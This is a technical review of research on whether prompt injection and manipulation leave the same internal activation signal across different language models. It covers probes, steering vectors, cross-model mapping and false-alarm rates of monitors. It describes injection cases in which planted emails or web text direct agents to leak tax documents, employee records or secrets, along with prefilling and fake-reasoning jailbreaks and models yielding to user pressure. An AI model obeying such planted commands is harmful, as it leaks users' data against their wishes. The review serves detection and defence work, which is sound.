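# Do prompt injection and manipulation leave the same internal signal in different language models?

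## Prompt injection, manipulation and the signals they leave inside a model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user's request. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which tend to differ when the text contains an injection. A simple classifier can often detect the difference before the model starts its reply. Nobody has settled whether the difference takes the same form in every model or whether engineers have to find it separately in each one.

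### Injections, jailbreaks and social pressure

The usual example of prompt injection is a malicious email. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending mail) to summarise unread messages. One message, sent by an attacker, tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it leaks the documents even though the user made no mistake. Such attacks have worked on commercial products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a case in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot pass internal data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything.

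The weakness lies in how applications feed text to a model. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, instructions and data do not reach a language model through separate channels. The user's request and the attacker's email arrive as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has to distinguish the instructions from the data.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt, perhaps framed as fiction or role play, to make the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes work on jailbreaks, which is concerned with what an instruction asks for, from work on injection, which is concerned with where the instruction came from. A line in a web page that tells the model to translate a paragraph into French is therefore an injection if the user never asked for a translation,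 even though the instruction is harmless.

A user can apply social pressure just by insisting, without a planted instruction or a forbidden request. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight current models 200 questions, then pushed a wrong answer, or a point of view on open questions, for three more turns. With reasoning switched off, the models had adopted the pushed answer by the end of 1.3% of conversations about plain facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that take many clues to check. Most of the yielding on these puzzles came from models that could not solve them in the first place. Models yielded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could. A classifier trained to detect yielding on hard puzzles might therefore actually be detecting uncertainty.

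These kinds of attack overlap in practice. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which uses a pretext to win the target's trust. One example from 2025 posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and told the assistant that it had full authorisation to fetch employee records. It worked half the time in testing. All of these attacks can be called "manipulative input", meaning any input intended to divert a model from its task or distort its judgement, but a model may not represent them all in the same way.

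### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The most relevant activations here are those of the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. In a mid-sized model, each activation holds several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning by itself.

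An example with three numbers illustrates the method. Suppose a toy model reads four emails, and an engineer records its activation at one layer, at the last token before each reply.

| Email | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, with injection | (3, 1, 2) | 8 |
| B, with injection | (5, 1, 0) | 14 |
| C, harmless | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| D, harmless | (1, 3, 2) | 0 |

The average of A and B is (4, 1, 1), and the average of C and D is (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the mean difference, (3, −1, 0). This is a direction in the model's activation space, and moving along it raises the first number, lowers the second a little and leaves the third unchanged. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this method familiar. The researchers subtracted average activations on harmless instructions from average activations on harmful ones, at every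 layer and at several token positions, and kept the candidate that best controlled whether the model refused. The method needs few examples; Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 32 prompts of each kind in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in a direction and adds up the products, which gives the dot product. Email A scores 3×3 − 1×1 + 0×2 = 8, and the table gives the other scores. With a threshold at 5, the probe flags A and B and passes C and D. A new email with activation (4, 2, 5) scores 10, so the probe flags it too. Engineers usually let an algorithm learn the direction that separates the two groups of labelled examples as cleanly as possible, which may differ from the mean difference. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that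 probes are commercially appealing because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Google now runs probes for cyber misuse in its Gemini products.

A steering vector is a vector that an engineer adds to the activation along a chosen direction, while the model is running, to see how the output changes. Adding (3, −1, 0) to harmless email D gives (4, 2, 2), which scores 10 and is on the injection side of the threshold. The engineer can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. Email B then becomes (0.8, 2.4, 0), which scores zero. In the work on refusal, adding the refusal direction makes a model decline harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with many harmful ones.

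A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies injections and has no effect on what the model does next. Steering at least shows that a direction affects behaviour, but it is a weak test of whether two directions are the same. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, many of them geometrically far apart, and found that adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way.

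### Counting catches and false alarms

Most studies of probes report one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose a probe gives four attacks the scores 14, 10, 8 and 3, and five harmless emails the scores 6, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Of the 20 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless email, the attack scores higher in all but one (3 against 6), so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95.

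A working monitor also needs a threshold. At 5, this monitor catches three of the four attacks and flags one of the five harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 20%. At 7, it catches the same three attacks and flags no harmless emails. The AUROC is 0.95 in both cases because it measures only how well the scores rank attacks above harmless emails.

When attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. Among a million inputs, of which 10,000 are attacks, it raises 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Attacks are much rarer on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They searched for known phrases, so they will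 have missed injections worded in other ways. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, the same monitor would raise about 76 true alarms and 10,000 false ones per million pages.

Measured detectors behave as the arithmetic predicts. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested classifiers that read the text itself, and the share of one classifier's alarms that were real fell from 0.893 to 0.070 as the number of harmless inputs per injection rose from 9 to 999. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals can have a high AUROC but catch few jailbreaks at a low false-positive rate. AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, whereas a deployed monitor has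 to use a strict one.

False alarms are also more common on some kinds of harmless text than others. When Google scanned web pages for injections, many of the hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The harmful-request probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Kale and Vishwanath trained injection probes on six models and found AUROCs near 1.00 in the usual test. They then tested each probe at the same point in the same task with the injection removed. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless versions. In simulated traffic with attacks in 1% of tool outputs (the emails, files and pages an agent fetches), that threshold would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a slower second check, which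 would take about 88 hours at one second each.

If a probe is moved to a new model and every score drops by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold may miss most attacks.

### One signal or many

Engineers fit a probe to the activations of one model, but developers replace their models every few months. The direction the probe uses cannot be reused directly in the new model, because training does not fix which position in the list of activations does which job. The third number in one model's list has no particular relation to the third number in another's. Fitting a new probe can require a lot of new data. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 agent runs for each model they studied. A probe that worked across models would avoid much of that work and would help protect a new model from its first day in use.

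Abdelnabi and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after it read outside text, and trained a linear classifier on the difference. The classifiers scored above 0.99 AUROC on all six models they tried. This shows that all six models carry a usable signal, but because each model had its own classifier, it doesn't show whether the signal is the same across models.

It is also somewhat unclear what such a signal indicates. An input can contain an injection that the model fails to recognise, and a model can recognise an injection and obey it anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran five detection methods on a Qwen model and a Gemma model and separated the attacks the model had obeyed from those it had not. On Qwen, a residual-stream probe trained to detect the presence of an injection reached 0.898 AUROC on failed attacks but only 0.637 on successful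 ones. A method that follows the model's attention, meaning which parts of the input it draws on as it prepares its reply, did better on successful attacks (0.949) than on failed ones (0.691). Both patterns held on Gemma, but the probe that scored highest overall on Qwen, at 0.836, scored lowest on Gemma, at 0.683. Anyone claiming that two models share "the injection signal" therefore has to specify whether they mean a signal of the attack's presence, the model's recognition of it or its success.

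The same signal may appear in different models. Language models learn from overlapping bodies of text, and developers train nearly all of them to do what users ask. Telling a planted command from ordinary content may be useful enough that each model learns the same distinction but stores it in different coordinates. An engineer could then run the same ordinary text through two models to work out how their coordinates correspond, and transfer the probe from one to the other without collecting new attacks.

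Alternatively, each model may have its own signal. Developers use different training data, different markers to separate a user's words from a fetched document, and different methods of teaching a model to resist attacks. Any of these differences could affect what happens inside the model when it processes an injection. A direction that detects injections well in one model might then correspond to nothing in another, or to something irrelevant such as formatting, and every new model would need its own labelled attacks and probe. The answer may also depend on how closely two models are related. Two sizes of Llama belong to one model family and share a design and much of their training, while Llama and Qwen come from different developers.

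## How directions in two different models can be compared

Suppose an engineer has trained one injection probe on Llama and another on Qwen, and each works well on its own model. The obvious way to check whether they use the same signal is to compare their directions, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

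Within a single model, the cosine between two directions can show whether they overlap. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for four kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Each vector was meant to make a model mention the hint in its written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors clearly overlapped, with cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. Between two different models, the cosine will usually be near zero, however much the models have in common.

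### Why the raw numbers do not line up

An activation is a list of numbers, and its length often differs between models. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* gives a length of 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B, while 4,096 is common in smaller models. A dot product pairs up the entries of two lists, so it is undefined for lists of different lengths. Cutting the longer list or padding the shorter one with zeros makes the calculation possible, but the result depends on the order of the entries, which is arbitrary.

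Even when two models' activations have the same width, the cosine between their directions can be misleading. In a toy model A, each activation is two numbers, (x, y). An engineer copies A to make model B, rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and adjusts the later layers to undo the rotation. The two models now give the same output for every input. An email with activation (3, 1) in A has activation (−1, 3) in B. The probe (1, 0) scores it 3 in A, and the probe (0, 1) scores it 3 in B. These probes agree on every email, yet the cosine between them is 0. If the engineer applies A's probe to B unchanged, the email scores −1, which is the second number of its activation in A with the sign flipped.

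Real models have the same freedom. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the activations at a layer and build its inverse into the following layers without changing the output. In practice, the choice is narrower because of normalisation, in which the model rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. Stretching the space along one axis would interfere with that step, but rotating, reflecting or evenly enlarging it would not. The angles between directions in one model therefore reflect how the model works, which is why the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues makes sense. The orientation of the whole space, however, depends on chance during training. Specifying a rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million angles, and there is little reason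 for two separate training runs to arrive at the same ones.

### How close to zero chance comes

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that if one direction is a random rotation of another in a space of H dimensions, their cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/H. For 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and roughly 80% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. The paper's bound puts the chance of a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 at less than three in a billion.

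In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (June 2026), Mitra trained probes on seven models to detect prefilling, a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from them. The probes used activations from the first few tokens the model itself generated. Mitra compared the probe directions in pairs for four of the models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B). Every cosine was under 0.02, and Mitra concluded that each model had a different detection direction.

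That conclusion would not follow even if the cosines were correct. They would be close to zero whether the four models had nothing in common or had exactly the same signal in four unrelated orientations. At a width of 4,096, six random pairs would all fall under 0.02 about a quarter of the time, so the result is unremarkable in either case. It is also unclear what Mitra calculated for Gemma, whose directions have 5,376 entries, because Mitra gives chance levels only for widths of 4,096 and 3,584 and does not explain how to match a longer vector with a shorter one. In November 2026 Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results, which include the cosines, unsupported.

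Even within one model, two directions for the same property can have a low cosine if they are computed differently. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed two directions for each of two properties, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. One direction was the mean difference between the two groups of examples, and the other was adjusted to separate the groups as cleanly as possible. The cosine between them was only 0.25 to 0.46. A direction that separates the groups well differs from the mean difference where examples vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the property. Comparisons between two models should therefore at least use the same kind of direction in each.

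### What "shared" can mean

People who say that two models share a signal may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it requires | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates | One list of numbers works as a probe in both models | Cosine |
| Same up to a linear map | A fixed linear function turns one model's activations into the other's and carries the direction with them | Ridge regression or orthogonal Procrustes |
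| Same layout of examples | Texts that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other | CKA or distances to anchors |
| Same effect on behaviour | Adding the direction changes both models' outputs in the same way | Steering |

The claim that two models share coordinates is the strongest of the four, and there is little reason to expect it to hold unless one model was derived from the other. In the rotation example, it fails completely even though the other three claims hold exactly.

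To fit a linear map from model A to model B, an engineer runs the same ordinary texts through both models and records their activations, h(A) and h(B), for each text. The engineer then finds the matrix M and offset b that bring M·h(A) + b as close as possible to h(B). If both models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, M has nearly 17 million entries, so an unrestricted fit can easily pick up noise. Ridge regression limits this by penalizing large entries, and the engineer chooses the penalty strength that predicts best on texts left out of the fit.

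Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter than a general linear map because it allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every length and angle. When the two models have different widths, it rotates the part of one space that it can match with part of the other. If the best rotation fits nearly as well as the best linear map, the two models' representations have nearly the same shape.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, using the activation at the last token. Llama, Qwen and Gemma split text into tokens differently, so they cut each piece at a word boundary to make it end on the same word in every model. They used no labels or examples of the property under study to fit the maps. If a probe still works after such a map transfers it from one model to another, both models must encode something useful for the task along directions that can be matched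 using ordinary text alone.

When a probe stops working after being mapped to another model, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because a poor map may have lost the signal. The maps accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in the target model's activations on Wikipedia text not used to fit them, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker therefore do not classify any pair of models as lacking a shared signal. Emails with planted commands probably resemble Wikipedia even less than film trivia or restaurant reviews do, so failures of injection probes would call for even more caution.

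**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares two models without fitting a map between them. For each model, the engineer makes a table showing how similar its activations are for every pair of texts, then measures how nearly proportional the two tables are. The version that Murphy and Brostow use averages 0 for unrelated tables and gives 1 for proportional ones. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the score. For example, two emails at (3, 1) and (1, 2) in model A have a dot product of 5, and so do their counterparts in model B, which are rotated by 90 degrees to (−1, 3) and (−2, 1). The models can also have different widths, because the size of each table depends only on the number of texts.

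However, CKA compares two models across a whole collection of texts, so a high score between Llama and Qwen is weak evidence that they share any single signal. Two models could score close to 1 because they arrange topics, languages and tones in the same way, even if only one of them had an injection direction, since that direction might account for a tiny part of the differences among texts.

**Anchors.** An engineer can also choose a fixed set of example texts and describe each new activation by its cosine with each of them. Suppose two anchor texts have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) in model A. The email at (3, 1) has cosines of 0.95 and 0.89 with them. In model B the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and the email is at (−1, 3), which gives the same cosines. A probe trained on these cosines would therefore run on B unchanged. The method depends on the angles between activations being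 the same in both models. If B's activations were instead A's with the first number doubled, the cosine between the two anchors would rise from 0.71 to 0.89, and the email's cosines would no longer match exactly across the models.

Steering tests what a direction does by adding it to each model and comparing the results, so the models don't need to share coordinates. But similar effects don't imply a shared direction, as Joad and colleagues showed with refusal directions. This is true even after a map has removed the difference in coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker mapped a sentiment direction into Gemma from each of the other two models. The mapped directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as that difference did.

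### Moving a probe and moving a steering vector

Steering vectors and probes have to be put through a map between two models in different ways, because a steering vector shifts an activation, whereas a probe only scores one. Sadeghi and Becker give a transfer rule for each and credit both rules to Chen and colleagues (2025).

Suppose the map from model A to model B takes an activation h to M·h + b, where M is a matrix and b is an offset. If we add a steering vector d to h, the mapped activation becomes M·(h + d) + b. It changes by M·d, because the offset cancels, so the steering vector for model B is M·d.

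A probe w in model A gives an activation the score w·h(A). When the engineer runs model B, only h(B) is available, so A's activation has to be estimated from it. This takes a map from B's activations to A's, with matrix N and offset c, so that h(A) is approximately N·h(B) + c. The score becomes w·(N·h(B) + c), which equals (Nᵀ·w)·h(B) + w·c, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns swapped). The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀ·w. The remaining term, w·c, is the same for every activation, so the engineer has to subtract it from the threshold.

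The two rules can give different results for the same vector. If model B stores the same two numbers as model A but doubles the first, then M is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1) and N is diag(0.5, 1). M maps the vector (1, 1) in model A to (2, 1) in model B, while N maps it to (0.5, 1).

- As a steering vector it becomes (2, 1). In A, it moves an activation from (3, 1) to (4, 2). In B, the same text starts at (6, 1), and adding (2, 1) gives (8, 2), which is where (4, 2) belongs.
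- As a probe it becomes (0.5, 1). In A, the activation (3, 1) scores 4. In B, the activation (6, 1) scores 0.5×6 + 1×1, which is also 4.

The cosine between (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) is 0.8, so one vector in A corresponds to two different directions in B. In A, a second text at (1, 4) scores 5, while the first text scores 4. In B, the second text is at (2, 4), and the correct probe, (0.5, 1), again gives it 5. But if the engineer uses (2, 1) as the probe, the first text scores 13 and the second scores 8, which reverses their order.

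For a pure rotation, the two rules give the same answer, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. The rules differ only to the extent that the map stretches some directions more than others. Maps between separately trained models seem to have this uneven stretching. Murphy and Brostow found that what the best linear map added to the best rotation was mostly rescaling along individual axes.

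Sadeghi and Becker also deliberately applied the steering rule to probes, for which it is the wrong rule. They transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment from Llama and Qwen models to Gemma 3 12B. The correct rule preserved 86% to 91% of the performance above chance, while the steering rule preserved between −10% and 17%. The negative value means that one of the probes ranked examples slightly backwards. An engineer who saw only the steering rule's results would probably have concluded that Gemma did not share the signal.

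Inverting the map from A to B usually doesn't give the best map from B to A. No inverse exists when the models' widths differ, and even when the widths are equal, the map that predicts best in one direction rarely undoes the map that predicts best in the other. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the two maps separately, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs together so that each would approximately undo the other.

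### Measuring what survives the move

The percentages above need a definition, because an AUROC of 0.5 is already worth nothing. Retained performance is the share of the target model's own above-chance performance that a transferred probe keeps:

retained performance = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (own AUROC − 0.5)

"Own AUROC" is the AUROC of a probe trained directly on the target model. If that probe reaches 0.96 and the transferred one reaches 0.89, retained performance is (0.89 − 0.5)/(0.96 − 0.5), or about 85%. A transferred probe that performs at chance gets 0%.

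The measure overstates how well transferred probes perform when the target's own probe is very good. AUROC cannot go above 1, so near the top of the scale, a large difference in how well two probes separate the groups produces only a small difference in AUROC. An alternative is to measure the gap between the two groups' average scores in units of their spread. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 and an AUROC of 0.89 to a gap of about 1.7, so the transferred probe has kept 70% of the separation instead of 85%. Sadeghi and Becker made the same conversion for all their probes, and the range fell from 81–91% to 65–79%.

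The loss can be even greater for a monitor. Under the same assumption, if the engineer sets each threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs, the model's own probe catches 56% of attacks, while the transferred probe, with retained performance of 85%, catches half as many (28%).

The ratio is also misleading when the target model's own probe is poor. If that probe has an AUROC of only 0.55 and a transferred probe reaches 0.60, retained performance is 200%, mostly because the denominator is small. Sadeghi and Becker left the ratio undefined when the target's own AUROC was below 0.6. It makes sense to report both AUROCs alongside the ratio.

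### Reasons to expect a shared signal, and reasons for doubt

The best-known argument that different models share representations is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow, they converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when one learns from text and another from images. Different training sets reflect the same world, so models that learn them well enough should end up with the same relations among concepts.

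Murphy and Brostow tested a version of this idea on 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 common words, they found the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. They compared the layout of those directions across 207 pairs of models from different families. The average similarity, measured by CKA, rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. They also fitted a single rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words between models. For steering, the rotation was 92% as effective as the best linear map.

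This is strong evidence that different families lay out vocabulary in similar ways, but it supports the hypothesis less than the headline figures suggest. The final table that each model uses to turn activations into words gave a CKA of 0.64 alone, without the other layers. Agreement grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it would keep rising. The experiment also tested only single words and did not measure injection, jailbreaks or any other manipulative input.

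It is unclear how far the argument extends to injection. Models may represent dogs and elephants similarly because their training data describe the same animals. Whether a sentence is an injection, however, depends on where it came from, and each developer trains its models to make that distinction in its own way. But commands are common in every large body of text, and injected commands usually look like other commands. Different models therefore seem more likely to share a signal for "this passage gives an order" than one for "this order came from someone without authority". A probe trained on injections might detect either signal.

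Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose more specifically that if two models use the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and train on the same data, a linear map with an offset will turn the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. They start from a universal set of features, written f(x) for a text x. Each model stores a compressed version, P·f(x) plus an offset, with its own matrix P. The map from the first model to the second recovers f(x) as well as possible from the first model's activations, then applies the second model's P. Both steps are linear, so the combined map is too.

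The derivation holds only if both models activate the same features with the same strength and the first model has kept every feature the second one uses. For example, if a small model stores an email's topic and whether it contains a command, but not where it came from, no linear map can reconstruct the email's origin for a larger model. Strictly speaking, the condition on training also means that the hypothesis does not cover transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which have different tokenizers and training data. Bello and colleagues tested it on models within one family.

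By contrast, in October 2025 Gupta and colleagues constructed two models that represent inputs differently but give the same output for every input. In their simplest case, which applies to a neural network or to kernel regression (an older statistical method), the first model computes a representation φ(x) of an input and takes its dot product with a fixed vector w. The second model uses the representation Q⁻¹·φ(x) and the fixed vector Qᵀ·w, for some invertible matrix Q. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so an attack that alters the input, such as a jailbreak written in text, works equally well on both models.

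An attack that alters the representation directly behaves differently. Adding δ to the first model's representation changes its output by w·δ, but adding the same δ to the second changes its output by w·(Q·δ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging choice for the first model, the ratio of the second effect to the first is the cosine of a random angle. In 4,096 dimensions, this ratio is typically about 0.01 in size, and half the time it is negative, which means the second model's output moves in the opposite direction. So a direction taken from one model can be useless in another that behaves identically on every input.

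The argument is correct, but it challenges only the assumption that the two models share coordinates. Gupta and colleagues build the second model from the first with a linear map, Q, so anyone who could estimate Q could transfer every probe and steering vector without loss. They make this exception too, saying that attacks on representations can transfer once the two models' geometries align.

A more serious problem is that such a map may not exist for this signal, since two models can behave alike for different reasons. Both might ignore a command planted in a web page, one because it tracks where the text came from and the other because it detects that the command is unrelated to the user's request. They would respond alike to most attacks, and an injection probe would work well on each. But no linear map could turn one signal into the other unless at least one of the models computed both.

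## Injection probes trained separately on many models

Several groups have tested how many models have an injection signal at all, which is useful to know before asking whether two models share one. They run similar attacks through each model, record its activations and fit a new linear probe to them. Each probe's vector is used only in the model it came from, so the models' coordinates don't need to match. The drawback is that the method never compares vectors from different models.

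### Activations before and after outside text

In TaskTracker, an early study of this kind from 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained probes on how six models' activations changed as the models read outside text. A planted command in that text adds a second task, whereas ordinary text supplies material for the task the model already has.

The commands in the training passages were ordinary requests, such as trivia questions, with no jailbreaks or malicious instructions. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.99 on test passages that contained both, so they did not depend on the vocabulary of known attacks.

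Two further tests suggest that the signal may be something like "here is another request to carry out". The probes tended to flag a question phrased as a direct instruction, but not the same question when it occurred naturally in a passage. The signal also fell considerably when the prompt included a warning that the passage contained instructions, for example from an old chat session, and that the model should ignore them. A probe that only responded to suspicious words should have been less sensitive to that warning. It is less clear whether the signal also reflects who made the request, because the clean passages contained no planted commands, legitimate or otherwise.

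### Eight agents on one benchmark

An injection can arrive at any step of an agent's task. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office, a Slack workspace and a travel service. Each time the agent was about to act, they recorded its activation just before the reply and labelled it positive if the latest tool output contained an injection and negative otherwise.

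Training used eight combinations of application, attack template and system prompt. The hardest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Dong and colleagues chose each model's best layer by its score on this same test, which slightly inflates the probe scores. Model size made little difference, and the smallest model reached 0.979. A probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with only 256 labelled examples.

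The signal also seems to predate the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Dong and colleagues replayed the same transcripts, as plain text, through the base versions of two Qwen models, which had learned only to continue text. New probes on these versions scored 0.964 and 0.945. If the signal comes mostly from pretraining, developers' different methods of teaching models to resist attacks matter less, and a common signal becomes more plausible. (A probe that had learned something superficial about the transcripts would also work on a base model, however.)

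Dong and colleagues then asked what each probe had picked up. They wrote 128 statements, such as "A tool result appears to contain malicious instructions", and made the model choose between each statement and its negation at the start of its private reasoning. The probability it gave to the statement served as its "belief". Each statement received the score

√(α × γ), with γ = 2 × (AUROC − 0.5),

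where α is the strength of the rank correlation between the belief and the probe's output, and the AUROC measures how well the belief predicts an injection. If the AUROC is below 0.5, γ is set to zero. On Qwen3-8B, the top statement was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond". It predicted injections with an AUROC of 0.947, so γ was 0.894. Its overall score of 0.613 therefore implies a rank correlation of about 0.42, which leaves much of the probe's behaviour unexplained.

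| Model | Best layer | Depth | Rank of "Prompt-injection risk is present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 20 of 24 | 83% | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 87 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 38 of 78 | 49% | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 92 of 93 | 99% | 4 |

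The plainest description of the signal never ranked first, and in Gemma it ranked 87th. The top statements for Gemma, GLM and Kimi, the three models that attacks fooled least often, were about injected instructions influencing what the model planned to do. Dong and colleagues conclude that models may use different cues for the same detection task. This is possible, but the rankings are weak evidence for it because the scores are sometimes close (0.706 for Kimi's top statement and 0.673 for its fourth), the method is sensitive to wording, and a correlation with a model's answers does not show what the probe detects.

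A result from within one model casts more doubt on the idea of a single shared direction. In Qwen3.5-9B, Dong and colleagues trained probes at four neighbouring tokens around the start of the reply and tested each probe at the other three positions. Probes often worked best where they had been trained. How well a probe worked at another position depended on the layer and on which of the two positions it had been trained at. So even within a single model, the direction for injections is not fixed from one token to the next. Model families also mark the start of a reply with different tokens, so it is unclear which positions in two models correspond.

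In an experiment they call cross-model detection, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B transcripts from other agents to read and applied Qwen3-8B's own probe to its activations. The probe did about as well as those trained on the agents that had produced the transcripts. This shows that Qwen3-8B can detect injections in other agents' transcripts, but it doesn't show that a probe transfers between models, because the probe was applied only to Qwen3-8B's activations. An engineer could use this method to monitor a closed model through a small open one.

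### Text that sounds like the user

Unlike the probes above, which learned from examples of injections, the probes that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* were given none. They wrapped identical copies of neutral web text in the different tags that chat models use to mark text as the user's words, a tool's output, the model's own reasoning and so on. In each model, they then trained a probe to tell which tags surrounded the text. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations.

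Ye and colleagues next applied the probes to messages that people had written to chatbots. They tested four models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Qwen, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They call the probability that a probe assigns to the user role "Userness". The messages scored 84% to almost 100% inside user tags. When the same messages were put inside tool tags, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page, Userness stayed at 76% to 88%, although it should have dropped to around zero. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. All four models therefore represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text inside user tags.

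This is better evidence of a common mechanism than high AUROCs across several models. The probes were not trained on attacks, so quirks of an attack benchmark cannot explain the result. The result also fits the explanation that injections work because the model mistakes the attacker for its user. But each model again had its own probe, so the four models could be making the same mistake along unrelated directions.

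Userness also predicted whether an attack would work, though Ye and colleagues tested this only on gpt-oss-20b. They put the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in 212 wrappers. Some wrappers claimed the command came from the user, while others labelled it as tool output or used meaningless filler. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role each wrapper declared.

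In a related attack that worked more widely, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning, written in the style of the target model, to harmful requests. Across six OpenAI models, rewriting the same argument in a plainer style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This shows that style affects behaviour, but showing that it does so through the role signal inside the model would require changing that signal.

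### Presence, recognition and success

Probes can be trained to detect whether an email contains an injection, whether the model recognizes the injection, or whether the injection succeeds. These probes can give different results for the same email without any of them being faulty, because their labels describe different things.

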